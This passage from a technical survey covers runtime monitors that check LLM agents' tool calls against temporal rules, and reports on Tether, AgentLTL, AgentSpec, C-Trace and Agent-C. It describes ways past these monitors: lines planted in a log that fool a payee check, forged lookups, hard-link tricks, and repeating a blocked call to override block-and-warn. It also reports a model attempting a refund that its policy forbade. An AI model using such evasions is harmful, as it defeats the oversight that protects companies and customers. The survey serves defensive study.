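The payee rule requires the monitor to trace where an account number came from, using a log that includes some text an attacker can write. Kekatos and colleagues planted one line in each attack run that the rule had flagged. The simple version of the check then accepted the attacker's account as a known payee in 94% of the banking runs, and the corresponding check on email recipients failed in 99% of cases. The planted line worked without having to fool a language model because the monitor itself used that line as evidence.

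The researchers then changed the definition of "known" so that a payee counts only if the account number was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. None of the planted lines passed this check, and the rates of detection and false alarms did not change. The fix covers only the kind of attack they tested. An attacker who controls the database that answers the lookup, or who can forge a lookup in the log, could still get past the check.

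The simple and improved checks give identical results on recordings without planted lines, as the second and third rows of the field comparison show. A developer who tested a monitor only on such recordings could not tell which version is safe.

*From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), distinguishes how a log's records came about from how well they are protected against later changes. The lookup check deals with the first. The second needs tamper-evident storage or signed records, and the survey found little reporting of either among the 71 works it reviewed. According to InfoQ, AWS similarly requires anyone who uses Dogwood to have trustworthy timestamps and authenticated events. Some systems check an agent's claim to be finished against an evidence ledger, which needs the same protection against changes.

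### Effects that a tool call doesn't show

A coding agent with shell access can do almost anything in a single tool call by running a script, so one call no longer corresponds to one action, as it has so far. *AgentSight* (2025), a tool for observing agents, illustrates how the application's log may show a successful "execute script" call while the operating system's records show a process writing to a file. Checking a rule about files requires the operating system's records.

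Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues (2026), in *Tether*, build a monitor from such records. It handles each shell command as follows:

1. Tether runs the command in a temporary layer over the file system, so that changes do not reach the real files. A proxy holds back any network request.
2. It records the system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file or send data.
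3. It translates them into eleven kinds of abstract action, such as read, copy and upload.
4. It checks each action against the policy. If all are allowed, it makes the changes permanent and forwards the network requests. Otherwise it discards them.

Suppose an agent is allowed to upload status reports to an outside site but must keep the company's inventory private. The agent uploads a report with `curl`, copies the inventory over the report with `cp`, and then runs the same `curl` command again. Tether labels every file, here as Public or Sensitive. It allows the first upload because the report is Public. The copy passes the inventory's Sensitive label to the report, so Tether denies the second upload.

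The label would also follow the data through any number of intermediate files. A rule over the list of past events would have to reconstruct that chain of copies, but Sistla and colleagues argue that existing languages for such rules can follow only a fixed number of steps.

System calls show which files a process read and wrote, but not which data went where. So if a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether gives the second file the first one's label, even if the script copied nothing. This avoids missed leaks but causes some false alarms. For instance, searching all files with `grep -r` opens the secret ones too, and Tether then treats the agent as having read them.

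Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded sessions from two benchmarks of system administration and software engineering. Tether blocked all 344 attacks that fell within its scope and raised false alarms on 74 of 1,590 benign sessions (4.7%). Of these false alarms, 50 involved changes to protected files that the task had not asked for, which some companies would want flagged, and 17 came from reads of sensitive files.

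The perfect detection rate may not hold on unfamiliar traces, because the researchers refined the policy by running it on the benchmark traces. The rate also excludes sessions with actions that Tether doesn't yet model, mainly background processes and database queries. Tether can block these actions outright, but it cannot follow data through them. Other attacks leave no suspicious trace at this level, such as harmful code written into a file that the agent is allowed to edit. The researchers estimate that 28.2% of sessions in one benchmark and 22.1% in the other require somebody to inspect the content.

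The translation from system calls can also have bugs. When the researchers set an attacking agent against an early version of Tether, 40% of the attacks succeeded, partly because Tether did not handle hard links, which give one file a second name. After two rounds of repairs, none succeeded. Tether also enforces only prohibitions, so it could apply Rule A but not Rule B.

### Several agents without a shared clock

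A trace is an ordered list, but when several agents work at once, there may be no single correct order. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example from code review. One agent tests a change to a program, another checks it for security problems, and a third, the committer, decides whether to merge it. The committer receives a message that the tests passed. The testing agent then finds a failure and sends a second message, but the committer has to decide before it arrives.

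A monitor with one central log, sorted by sending time, would place the failure before the decision and block the merge. The committer cannot apply that rule, because it does not know about the failure. Causal Past Logic evaluates each rule using only the events that could have influenced the agent making the decision. The main condition for a merge is:

@TestRunner((status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending) S status = passed)

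The operator S ("since") means that the right-hand side was true at some point and the left-hand side has been true ever since. The prefix @TestRunner moves the evaluation to the testing agent's latest event that the committer can know about. A second condition requires the test result to be for the version of the code that the committer is about to merge.

Each agent keeps a vector clock, a list with one counter per agent, to track which events it can know about. Suppose the testing agent starts a test (event 1), records a pass (2) and reports it (3). The report carries the number 3, which the committer stores. The testing agent then records a failure (4) and sends a second report (5), which has not yet arrived. The committer's counter for the testing agent is still 3, where the status is "passed", so the condition holds and the merge goes ahead. When the second report arrives, the counter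 rises to 5 and the same condition fails.

Each message also carries the current truth values of the formulas, so the committer never needs the testing agent's full log. Bollig proved that this method always gives the verdict that the logic prescribes, and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. For the code-review example, the monitor takes less than 0.1 milliseconds per event and adds 1.2 kilobytes to each message. The extra data grows with the number of agents, in one series of tests from 1.1 kilobytes with two agents to 17 kilobytes with 32.

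These measurements cover speed and message size, not how many bad merges the monitor would prevent in practice. In the example, the monitor permits a merge that the testing agent has already found faulty. If that is unacceptable, the workflow must make the committer wait for a final report, because no rule can use a message that has not arrived.

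## Checking each action before it runs

Once a program has turned the agent's log into typed events, a monitor can check each requested tool call before it runs. The check takes only a few steps. It is harder to determine which rules the monitor can decide at that point and what it should do with a call that breaks one.

### The prefix check

Before the session starts, a compiler turns each rule into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one event at a time. *When Automata Meet Streams* (2026), which uses such automata in planning robot tasks, describes the state that matters for blocking, called a *rejecting sink*. The automaton enters this state, from which it can never reach an accepting state, when the events so far have violated the rule no matter what follows.

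*Soteria* (2026), a planning and enforcement system for agents, uses one operation before each call and another after it. With automata, the check runs as follows:

1. When the agent requests a call, the monitor adds it provisionally to the prefix, with its arguments but no result.
2. The monitor advances each rule's automaton by this one event.
3. If any automaton enters its sink, the monitor refuses the call, removes the provisional event and returns the reason to the agent.
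4. Otherwise, the tool runs. The monitor then records the event with its result and rechecks any rule that depends on the result.

For the refund agent, Rule A (no refund before identity is verified) needs three states: unverified, verified and the sink. Rule B (a notice follows every refund) needs two, for whether the agent owes a notice or not. Rule C (the session reaches a decision) also needs two. Suppose the agent asks for a refund straight away and then follows the procedure:

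| What happens | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| the session opens | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated |
| the agent requests a refund | would be permanently violated, so the monitor refuses | no change | no change |
| the customer passes the identity check | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated |
| the refund goes through | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated | permanently satisfied |
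| the notice goes out | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | permanently satisfied |

The refusal doesn't change the state of any of the three automata, so the agent can continue. Rule A's automaton changes state only when the identity check returns a pass, because requesting a check doesn't show that it passed. If the agent requests the check and the refund in one batch, the monitor has to refuse the refund or hold it until the check returns. Rules B and C have no sink, so they never cause a refusal, and the monitor can only judge them when the session ends.

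Advancing the automata separately can miss a conflict between rules. Suppose the company adds a rule that the agent must not contact a customer after closing the case. An agent that pays a refund and then closes the case before sending the notice has not irreversibly broken either this rule or Rule B, but it can no longer satisfy both. A single automaton for the combined rules would detect this and block the closure. In the worst case, though, its number of states is the product of the separate automata's state counts.

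*Formal Methods Meet LLMs* uses formula progression instead of automata. After each event, the program rewrites the rule as the condition the rest of the trace must satisfy. Rule A becomes "true" after an identity check and "false" after an unverified refund. Rule B becomes "F notify, and G(refund → F notify)" after a refund, and the notice restores the original rule. A company can therefore add or drop a rule during a session without compiling anything.

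The check takes little time compared with a single call to a language model or tool, which takes tens to hundreds of milliseconds. In *Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents*, Kahani, Barati and Addae (2026) timed the evaluation of four rules on an ordinary laptop. The median was 1.8 microseconds per event, and 95% of events took no more than 3.6 microseconds.

A monitor that works this way permits any call that no rule forbids. Barke and Murali describe the opposite default, in which the agent may do only what someone has listed. That default would stop the password leak in their email example without a rule about passwords.

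The monitor also doesn't need all the information the agent has. In *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), a temporal monitor guards six operations of a computer incident-response agent, including destructive repairs and reports to outsiders. Ordinary application code validates approvals and classifies content, so the monitor never receives raw credentials or reports. The paper includes only four runs with a small language model, enough to demonstrate the mechanism but not to estimate how much harm it would prevent.

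### Which rules a prefix can settle

According to *AgentLTL*, a monitor can enforce a rule during a session if and only if the rule has a *bad prefix*, one that puts the rule's automaton in the sink. Rules in *AgentLTL* refer to typed calls, each with a tool name, arguments, a result and a position. They combine the temporal operators with ready-made conditions, such as "the agent called `search` with this argument", and can quantify over values in the trace, such as every file the agent read.

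Many of these rules have a part that a prefix can settle and a part that it can't:

| Rule | Broken during the session by | Broken at the end by |
|---|---|---|
| never call tool t | a call to t | nothing further |
| call t exactly n times | call number n + 1 | too few calls |
| take branch t, not branch u | a call to u | no call to t |
| call u within k calls of t | k calls after t without u | stopping before u |
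| every search leads to a citation | nothing | a search with no later citation |

A monitor therefore has to check most enforceable rules again when the session ends. The ready-made conditions also need to be used with care. In *AgentLTL*, "verify before refund" is false if either call never occurs, so, unlike Rule A, it fails a session in which the agent properly declines the refund.

For finished traces, the framework computes a compliance score between 0 and 1. Each rule has a weight, and the score is

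C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

In one recorded run, the agent had to fetch three numbers, process each one and add up the results. The run had six rules with weights 2, 2, 3, 3, 3 and 4, which sum to 17. The agent satisfied all six, so C = 1. If it had added up the results before processing the numbers, it would have broken the ordering rule, which has weight 4, and C would have been 1 − 4/17, or about 0.76.

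The weights are a design choice. Rules about the overall order of calls have weight 4 and rules about exact values have weight 1, so that one arithmetic slip doesn't lower the score too much. A graded score is useful for benchmarks and training, but not for deciding whether to pay a refund, because a session with an unverified refund is non-compliant even if it scores 0.76.

### Seven models under three settings

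The *AgentLTL* experiments used twelve kinds of task at five levels of difficulty, with reference solutions of 2 to 50 calls. The tools had names like `tool_a` and did simple integer arithmetic, so a model could not rely on knowing what the tools usually do. A program generated the rules for each task from its reference solution. Seven models each did 360 runs in each of three settings:

- **Baseline:** the agent runs to the end, and the program scores the trace afterwards.
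- **Block-and-warn:** the monitor blocks a violating call and returns a warning. If the agent's very next call is identical, the monitor treats it as a deliberate override and lets it run.
- **Soft-block:** the monitor blocks the call and reports the violation, but ends the run after three violations of the same rule.

In the results below, C is the mean compliance score and "correct" is the share of runs with the right final answer.

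| Model | C, baseline | C, block-and-warn | C, soft-block | Correct, baseline | Correct, block-and-warn | Correct, soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 | 0.717 | 0.623 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 | 0.961 | 0.877 | 50.8% | 91.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 | 0.829 | 0.799 | 43.3% | 40.3% | 41.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 | 0.867 | 0.530 | 55.6% | 78.6% | 32.5% |
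| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 | 0.896 | 0.937 | 98.9% | 84.2% | 91.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 | 0.823 | 0.739 | 94.4% | 71.1% | 64.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 | 0.891 | 0.724 | 82.8% | 76.7% | 59.7% |

Block-and-warn raised compliance for five of the seven models, mainly because most of their mistakes were in the order of calls. The models often batched steps that they should have taken one at a time, and a warning reaches the agent while it can still take them in the right order. DeepSeek-V4-Flash passed 11.9% of the checks on overall order at baseline and 76.1% with warnings. Warnings also kept agents working when they would otherwise have stopped, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash made about six more calls per run as a result. The two models that lost compliance, both from the Qwen family, had the highest baseline scores and so had the least to gain.

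Soft-block applies the same rules but ends the run, which removes every step the agent had yet to take. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the pass rate on overall order still rose, to 34.7%, but the pass rate on choosing the right branch fell from 65.2% to 21.2%. The paper's text describes soft-block as the worst setting for four of the seven models. By the paper's own figures, soft-block is worst for three models on compliance (Qwen3-Next, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi) and for five on correct answers.

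Block-and-warn raised the average rate of correct answers by about two percentage points, but only because of large gains for Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The other five models got worse. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had been reaching the right answer 94.4% of the time while passing only 15.3% of the checks on overall order, and enforcing the order lowered its accuracy by 23 points. *AgentLTL* gives no settled explanation for when enforcement helps and when it hurts.

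One likely cause is that the rules come from a single reference solution, so they may forbid other orders that work equally well. The harness also seems to have blocked more than the bad-prefix test allows. The rules on arguments require only that a call with certain arguments occur at some point, and the rule on overall order requires only that the order appear somewhere within the trace. A wrong call doesn't prevent either kind of rule from being satisfied later. Yet these two kinds account for 92% of the roughly 135,000 blocks.

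Agents used the override after only about 2% of blocks. But a company couldn't use block-and-warn for Rule A, because an agent could get the unverified refund by repeating its request.

### Grounded answers and training

A monitor can also check the final answer before it reaches the user. The grounding rule in *AgentLTL* requires every file path, function or identifier in the answer to appear in something the agent retrieved. *AgentLTL* tests the rule on 160 questions about where a Python project defines a given function or class. With the default prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% correctly and Gemma-4-31B answered 48.8% correctly, but none of these correct answers passed the rule.

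The paper's explanation is that the models answered from memory. As evidence, its main text says that correct answers became rarer as projects became less popular, but its detailed results show the reverse, with 52.0% correct on the least popular projects and 24.0% on the most popular. At least some of the cases have a simpler explanation. The rule counts only files the agent opened, so an agent that saw a path in a folder listing and guessed correctly also fails.

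Under a stricter prompt, the models had to answer only from files they had read or refuse. More answers then passed, but 91.7% of the passing answers from Qwen3.5-397B were refusals. A refusal names no files, so it can't break the rule. An answer can also pass and be wrong if the agent read the wrong file and cited it. This happened in 48.4% of runs with the smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

The compliance score can also help train a model to break fewer rules. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small model, on 300 examples. Half of the reward was C, a quarter was for a correct answer, and a quarter was for similarity to the reference solution. On 39 tasks with patterns left out of training, correct answers rose from 7.7% to 46.2% and mean compliance rose from 0.628 to 0.803. Correct answers rose by about as much on 39 tasks with unfamiliar tool names.

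On the full benchmark, correct answers rose from 13.4% to 57.2%, while the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1. This suggests the model learned to follow procedures rather than repeat particular sequences of tool names. But the reward also included correctness and similarity, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the compliance score. On one pattern with nested loops, correct answers fell from 85.7% to 14.3%, though it had only seven test cases.

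### AgentSpec: triggers, predicates and responses

Many companies would find it easier to write a rule as "when this happens, if that is true, do this". Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, built a rule language in this form. Each rule has a trigger, a set of predicates and a response. Rule A could look like this:

```
rule @verify_before_refund
trigger Refund
check !customer_verified
enforce stop
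end
```

The trigger is an event, such as a requested action, a change in the environment or the agent's attempt to finish. The predicates are ordinary functions that return true or false, and the response applies only if all are true. Rules have no temporal operators, so the rule writer has to write the code for `customer_verified` that searches the earlier steps. This gives the writer more freedom than a formula would, but no general method can then tell whether a rule has a bad prefix.

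The language provides four responses: stopping the agent, asking the user to approve the action, having the language model reconsider, and carrying out an action chosen in advance. In the paper's example, an agent may transfer money to a family member freely but has to ask the user before paying anyone else.

Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent. The coding agent received 750 risky instructions in 25 categories and tried to run a program in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs. In two categories, the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw. Without those categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91%, which fits the paper's headline figure of over 90%. When the researchers reviewed the flagged programs, they let 58 through as harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so unfamiliar risks would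 probably be harder to catch.

The rules stopped a simulated household robot from completing any of the hazardous tasks in ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop. Without the rules, it completed up to 78.6% of the hazardous tasks in a category. The rules reduced its completion of safe tasks only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. A self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight test scenarios, using rules adapted from earlier work on those scenarios.

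Rules written by OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, were weaker. They stopped 87.3% of the risky programs and prevented five of the eight driving violations. For the robot, the paper reports a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 71.0%, so the rules missed more than a quarter of the hazards. Some rules were also too broad. Given a vague instruction about pouring liquids safely, the model wrote a rule that banned all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

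Evaluating the predicates took an average of 2.8 milliseconds for the coding agent, whose runs averaged 25.4 seconds, and 1.1 milliseconds for the robot, whose runs averaged 9.8 seconds. The response can take much longer, because a person may need minutes to approve an action and a self-check requires another call to the language model.

### Accepted and audit traces

If the monitor refuses a call, somebody has to decide whether the call belongs in the trace. Suppose the refund agent requests a refund, gets a refusal, verifies the customer, and then pays and sends a notice. If the refused request stays in the trace that the monitor checks, Rule A is permanently violated, and the monitor would refuse every later call. If the monitor deletes the request, an investigator will never learn that the agent made it.

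C-Trace, a monitor by Kahani and colleagues, solves this by keeping two traces. The *accepted trace* omits blocked events, and the monitor uses it to judge later calls. The *audit trace* keeps every event and the monitor's decision about it. For the refund agent, the accepted trace would be verify, refund, notify, which satisfies all three rules. The audit trace would also contain the blocked refund. A rule that calls a supervisor after three blocked attempts would need the audit trace.

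C-Trace enforces four requirements based on the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. The agent needs consent before using personal data, unless the company has another legal basis. It may use data only for declared purposes, and only the data that each purpose requires. It must not disclose a person's data after that person has asked for its deletion. The monitor forwards each event, blocks it, or redacts it and checks it again. For example, if an agent adds a customer's date of birth to an order lookup, the monitor can remove the date and let the lookup proceed.

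In the paper's main example, a customer tells a shopping agent, "I already consented to marketing yesterday", and the agent tries to send a marketing email. C-Trace blocks the email because the customer's claim appears in the trace only as a message, and only the company's consent system can create a consent event.

The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents, using 400 attack dialogues per agent. They instructed the underlying model, GPT-4o mini, not to refuse requests, so that only the monitor could prevent a violation. Without the monitor, all 100 consent attacks on the shopping agent succeeded. With the monitor, no attack on any agent succeeded, and none of the 400 harmless dialogues triggered a false alarm.

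These results assume that the monitor always recognises which kinds of personal data an event contains. When the researchers randomly hid 10% of those labels, up to 12% of violations got through, depending on the agent and the type of attack. With half of the labels hidden, up to 60% got through. Adding wrong labels at a rate of 10% caused false alarms in up to 16% of harmless dialogues. Hiding labels did not affect the limit on declared purposes, because the monitor takes the purpose from the company's policy and the request.

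### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider proved that a monitor that can only watch a program and halt it can enforce only prohibitions. The monitor can't predict what the program will do next, and the program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't allow steps that break the policy even if a later step would repair it. This rules out enforcing an obligation such as sending a notice after each refund, because every session that meets the obligation passes through a point where the refund has been paid but the notice hasn't been sent.

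One of Schneider's examples closely resembles the refund agent. After a customer pays for a service, the monitor forbids the seller from doing anything except providing it, but it can't stop the seller from doing nothing. Similarly, a monitor could block every call except `notify` after a refund, but it could not make the agent send the notice.

Schneider also considered monitors that report a violation to the program and let it try something else. Adding this option to halting doesn't let a monitor enforce any new policies, so in theory a strict version of block-and-warn is no stronger than halting. In the *AgentLTL* experiments, however, warnings made a large difference to the models.

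Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, studied monitors that can also suppress the program's actions and insert new ones. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), they proved that such monitors can enforce every prohibition that a halting monitor can, and some obligations. They require the monitor to be *sound*, so that the actions that take effect always satisfy the policy, and *transparent*, so that it preserves the meaning of runs that already satisfy the policy.

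This could be applied to Rule B in two ways. The monitor could hold back the refund until the agent requests the notice, then release both, so nobody outside would see a refund without a notice following it. But the agent may need the result of the refund before it can write the notice. Holding back works better for file changes, which Tether, the monitor that tracks shell commands, already keeps in a temporary layer until it has checked them. Alternatively, the monitor could send the notice itself, and AgentSpec's preset actions would be enough for this. That is reasonable for a standard notice but not for a reply that requires judgment.

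Even a prohibition may be impossible to enforce if the event that breaks it is outside the monitor's control. In 2012, Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, separated the actions that a monitor can prevent from those that it can only observe, such as the ticking of a clock. They compare two policies:

- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units. A monitor can enforce this because it can block the login, even though it can't prevent the failure or stop the clock.
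- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units, unless the system stops first. A monitor can't enforce this because the clock tick that breaks the policy will come whatever the monitor does.

The same distinction applies to the refund agent's time limits. A monitor can enforce the rule that an identity check must be no more than ten minutes old by refusing the refund. It can't enforce the rule that a notice must follow within an hour unless it can send the notice itself. Messages from customers and actions by other people are also events it can only observe.

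Basin and colleagues showed that, for any rule a finite automaton can express, a program can decide whether a monitor can enforce the rule and, if so, construct the monitor. These rules include all propositional LTLf formulas. Khoury and Hallé's *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) replaced the two categories of action with a range of levels of control. This suits agents, since a harness may be able to block one tool, edit the arguments of another and only log a third.

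A monitor can refuse to end a session when the agent calls `done`, as in MENTOR, but if the process crashes or the budget runs out, it can only record that a notice is missing.

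## Judging a session when it ends

Whether an agent may finish depends on whether the trace so far satisfies each rule and whether later events could change that. The four running verdicts are the four combinations of answers to these two questions.

### The four running verdicts

De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2020), in *Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, give exact definitions. A continuation is any finite list of further events, and after a given prefix a rule is:

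- **permanently satisfied** if the prefix satisfies it and every continuation keeps it satisfied;
- **temporarily satisfied** if the prefix satisfies it but at least one continuation would violate it;
- **temporarily violated** if the prefix doesn't satisfy it but at least one continuation would;
- **permanently violated** if the prefix doesn't satisfy it and no continuation would.

Each prefix has exactly one verdict. The definitions count every continuation the notation allows, however unlikely. A missing notice is therefore only a temporary violation, even if the agent cannot send one because the email server is down.

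The four verdicts come from work by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2010) on programs that may run forever. In their version, all continuations are infinite and the two temporary verdicts are "presumably true" and "presumably false". Medhat, Joshi and colleagues (2014) use this version in *Accelerated Runtime Verification of LTL Specifications with Counting Semantics*. De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues (2014) gave the finite version a formal basis in *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring*, because business processes normally end. *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (2026) still uses the same four verdicts, with "current" in place of "temporary".

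The two versions can disagree. Suppose a company requires every message to get a later reply, and its log counts replies as messages. An endless conversation could satisfy this rule, so the older version gives "presumably false" after the first message. No finite conversation can satisfy it, because the last message never gets a reply. The finite version therefore reports a permanent violation at the first message, which alerts the rule's author to the mistake.

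A program can work out the verdicts before the session starts. It builds a deterministic automaton for the rule and labels each state according to the states reachable from it:

| Is the state accepting? | States reachable from it | Label |
|---|---|---|
| yes | only accepting ones | permanently satisfied |
| yes | at least one non-accepting | temporarily satisfied |
| no | at least one accepting | temporarily violated |
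| no | no accepting ones | permanently violated |

During the session, the monitor only has to read the label of the current state. Rule A (no refund before identity is verified) starts in an accepting state, since an agent may decline a refund without verifying anyone. An unverified refund would still lead to the sink, so the starting state is labeled "temporarily satisfied".

Rules about amounts and other data are harder to judge while a session is running than after it ends. *Monitoring Data-aware Temporal Properties (Extended Version)* (2026) cites a proof that, once rules can include linear arithmetic on real numbers, no procedure can compute the running verdict in every case. The difficulty comes from the infinitely many ways the session could continue. After the session ends, a program only has to evaluate the rule on the recorded values, so a company can still use such rules to judge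 finished sessions.

### When the agent may stop

An ended session has no continuations, so only the first question remains. Permanently and temporarily satisfied rules both hold, and the others are broken. The session is *complete* if every rule holds and *non-compliant* if at least one is broken. This gives a stopping rule for the agent:

- If every rule is permanently or temporarily satisfied, the agent may stop.
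- If a rule is temporarily violated and none is permanently violated, the agent must continue.
- If a rule is permanently violated, the session will be non-compliant whether the agent stops or continues.

For the refund agent, Rule B requires a notice after every refund and Rule C requires a decision. An orderly session goes as follows:

| Event | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | May the agent stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
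| start | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated | no, it has made no decision |
| verify | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated | no, it has made no decision |
| refund | permanently satisfied | temporarily violated | permanently satisfied | no, the notice is missing |
| notify | permanently satisfied | temporarily satisfied | permanently satisfied | yes |
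| stop | holds | holds | holds | the session is complete |

Rule B is only temporarily satisfied when the agent stops, because another refund would require another notice. If a completion gate required permanent satisfaction, this agent could never finish.

In the next session, the monitor only observes, and the agent pays before it verifies:

| Event | Rule A | Rule B | Rule C | Can the session still comply? |
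|---|---|---|---|---|
| start | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated | yes |
| refund | permanently violated | temporarily violated | permanently satisfied | no |
| verify | permanently violated | temporarily violated | permanently satisfied | no |
| notify | permanently violated | temporarily satisfied | permanently satisfied | no |
| stop | broken | holds | holds | the session is non-compliant |

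Stopping this agent right after the refund would have left Rule B violated as well. The verdicts on the other rules are therefore still useful after a permanent violation, because they show what the agent still has to do for the customer.

A specification can also include what De Giacomo and colleagues define as a *compensation* rule, which applies only once another rule is permanently violated. For example, the refund agent might have to alert the fraud team after an unverified refund. An alert sent earlier in the session about something else would satisfy the simplest form of this rule, so a stricter form counts only what happens after the violation. With either form, Rule A stays violated, and the compensation rule gets its own verdict.

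Making these distinctions requires a rule in a formal language. The completion gates of Bhardwaj and colleagues are hand-written code that inspects the agent's output, so nobody can generate a monitor from them automatically. Such a gate can show that the work fails a test, but not whether the failure is repairable.

### Rules that conflict

Judging each rule separately can hide a problem, as it did when the refund agent closed a case before sending the notice. De Giacomo and colleagues give the example of a ticket-booking process. After paying, a customer must eventually collect a ticket, and no customer may both collect a ticket and cancel. Other rules allow only one payment, require payment before collection, and require anyone who pays to accept the terms. In one session, a customer pays, accepts the terms and then cancels:

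| Event | Payment leads to a ticket | No ticket with a cancellation | All rules together |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied | temporarily satisfied |
| pay | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated |
| accept terms | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | temporarily violated |
| cancel | temporarily violated | temporarily satisfied | permanently violated |
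| end | broken | holds | broken |

The cancellation does not change the verdict on either rule alone. The customer could still satisfy the first rule by collecting a ticket, but that would break the second. A *conflict* is a situation like this one, in which the conjunction of the rules is permanently violated although no single rule is.

If an agent applied the stopping rule to separate verdicts, it would keep working after the cancellation, because one rule is only temporarily violated. The decision about whether continuing is worthwhile should therefore depend on the combined automaton's verdict. De Giacomo and colleagues also run the separate automata to identify which rules are involved. The combined automaton can also be used to list the events that would cause a permanent violation. After the payment, the list contains a second payment and the cancellation.

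This exposes a mistake in the example. The paper says a customer may always cancel unless they collect the ticket, but under its rules, cancelling after payment is always a violation. One remedy is to change the first rule so that a payment must lead to a ticket or a cancellation. The paper instead sets a priority between rules. If they can no longer all hold, a further rule requires the session to satisfy the preferred one, here the ban on having both a ticket and a cancellation. The original specification is still broken, but the priority determines what should happen next.

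### Agent-C's two endings

Existing agent monitors differ somewhat in how they check the end of a session. *Soteria* evaluates all its rules on the final trace, and *AgentLTL* also waits until then to evaluate "eventually" rules. In *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026), a gate permits completion only when every applicable mandatory obligation is satisfied.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method for individual calls and for the end of a session. In the rule language of its monitor, Agent-C, `Before` can express Rule A, `After` can express Rule B and `Exists` can express Rule C, at least for attempted refunds. Rules can also look up the current state of the company's systems. One shop policy allows refunds only to the original payment method or an existing gift card, so the rule looks up how the customer paid, which the trace may not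 show.

Agent-C relies on an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any values can make a logical formula true. When the language model proposes a tool call, the check goes as follows:

1. Agent-C adds the call to the trace and translates the trace and the rules into one formula.
2. The solver determines whether some complete trace begins with these events and satisfies all the rules.
3. If so, the call runs. If not, Agent-C discards it and has the model generate another.
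4. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C adds an error message to the prompt, so that the model can take it into account at its next step.

Kamath and colleagues call a prefix "compliant" if it passes this test, which in the terms used here means only that the rules together are not permanently violated. A refund without a notice passes because a notice could still follow. The solver checks all the rules at once, so it would also detect a conflict between them.

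The test becomes stricter when the model writes a message without a tool call. Agent-C then adds an end marker, `End_safe`, after which no tool call may occur, and runs the solver again. The formula can now be true only if the trace already satisfies every rule. If it does, the session ends and the user receives the message. Otherwise, the session ends with `End_error` and an empty message. In this case, according to the paper, "there might be some pending tool calls".

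Under Agent-C, if the refund agent pays Alice and tries to finish without notifying her, the session ends in `End_error`. Agent-C doesn't send the agent back to do the missing step, so Alice gets neither the notice nor the closing message. MENTOR instead blocks the call to `done` and leaves the session open.

Agent-C's formal model also treats every message without a tool call as the end of the session. If the agent refunded one order and then asked Alice about another, the check would run when the agent asked the question, before it could send the notice. A harness for longer conversations would have to distinguish questions from closing messages.

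### What Agent-C guarantees

Kamath and colleagues prove two main results. The first is that if a prefix is compliant in their sense and Agent-C allows a call, the prefix extended by that call is also compliant. The second is that every session that ends in `End_safe` satisfies the specification.

The proof goes through the session one step at a time. Agent-C checks every call and every safe ending with the solver, so these steps cannot break a rule. The only other step that changes the trace is the arrival of a tool's result. To keep a result from changing a verdict after the check, the language lets a rule refer to a call's result only if that call came before the current one.

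This restriction affects Rule C. `Exists` can refer to a call's arguments but not its result, so it can't distinguish a confirmed refund from a rejected one. A developer could get around this by adding a tool that records a confirmed refund and can run only after a refund succeeds. Kamath and colleagues use a similar bookkeeping tool to record customers' approvals.

The second theorem covers only safe endings, so a monitor that ended every session in `End_error` would also satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes that the rules are right and that no other process changes the company's data during the session. The solver has a two-minute limit, and the algorithm accepts only a positive answer. If time runs out, Agent-C refuses the call or reports an error ending, even if the agent has done nothing wrong.

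Some specifications contradict themselves from the start. If, before any event has occurred, the solver finds no complete trace that satisfies the rules, no session can end safely. A developer can run this check once, before deploying the agent.

### The Agent-C experiments

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on the 115 retail and 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They added 17 adversarial tasks to each set, in which the customer wants something the policy forbids. In one, a customer who paid by credit card insists on a refund to PayPal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund, although its prompt contained the policy. With Agent-C, the agent refused and passed the case to a human.

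*Conformance* is the share of ordinary tasks in which the agent followed the policy. *Utility* is the share in which it followed the policy and also completed the task. *Harm* is the share of adversarial tasks in which it broke the policy and did what the customer wanted. Each cell gives the retail figure and then the airline figure:

| Model | Conformance, no monitor | Utility, no monitor | Utility, Agent-C | Harm, no monitor |
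|---|---|---|---|---|
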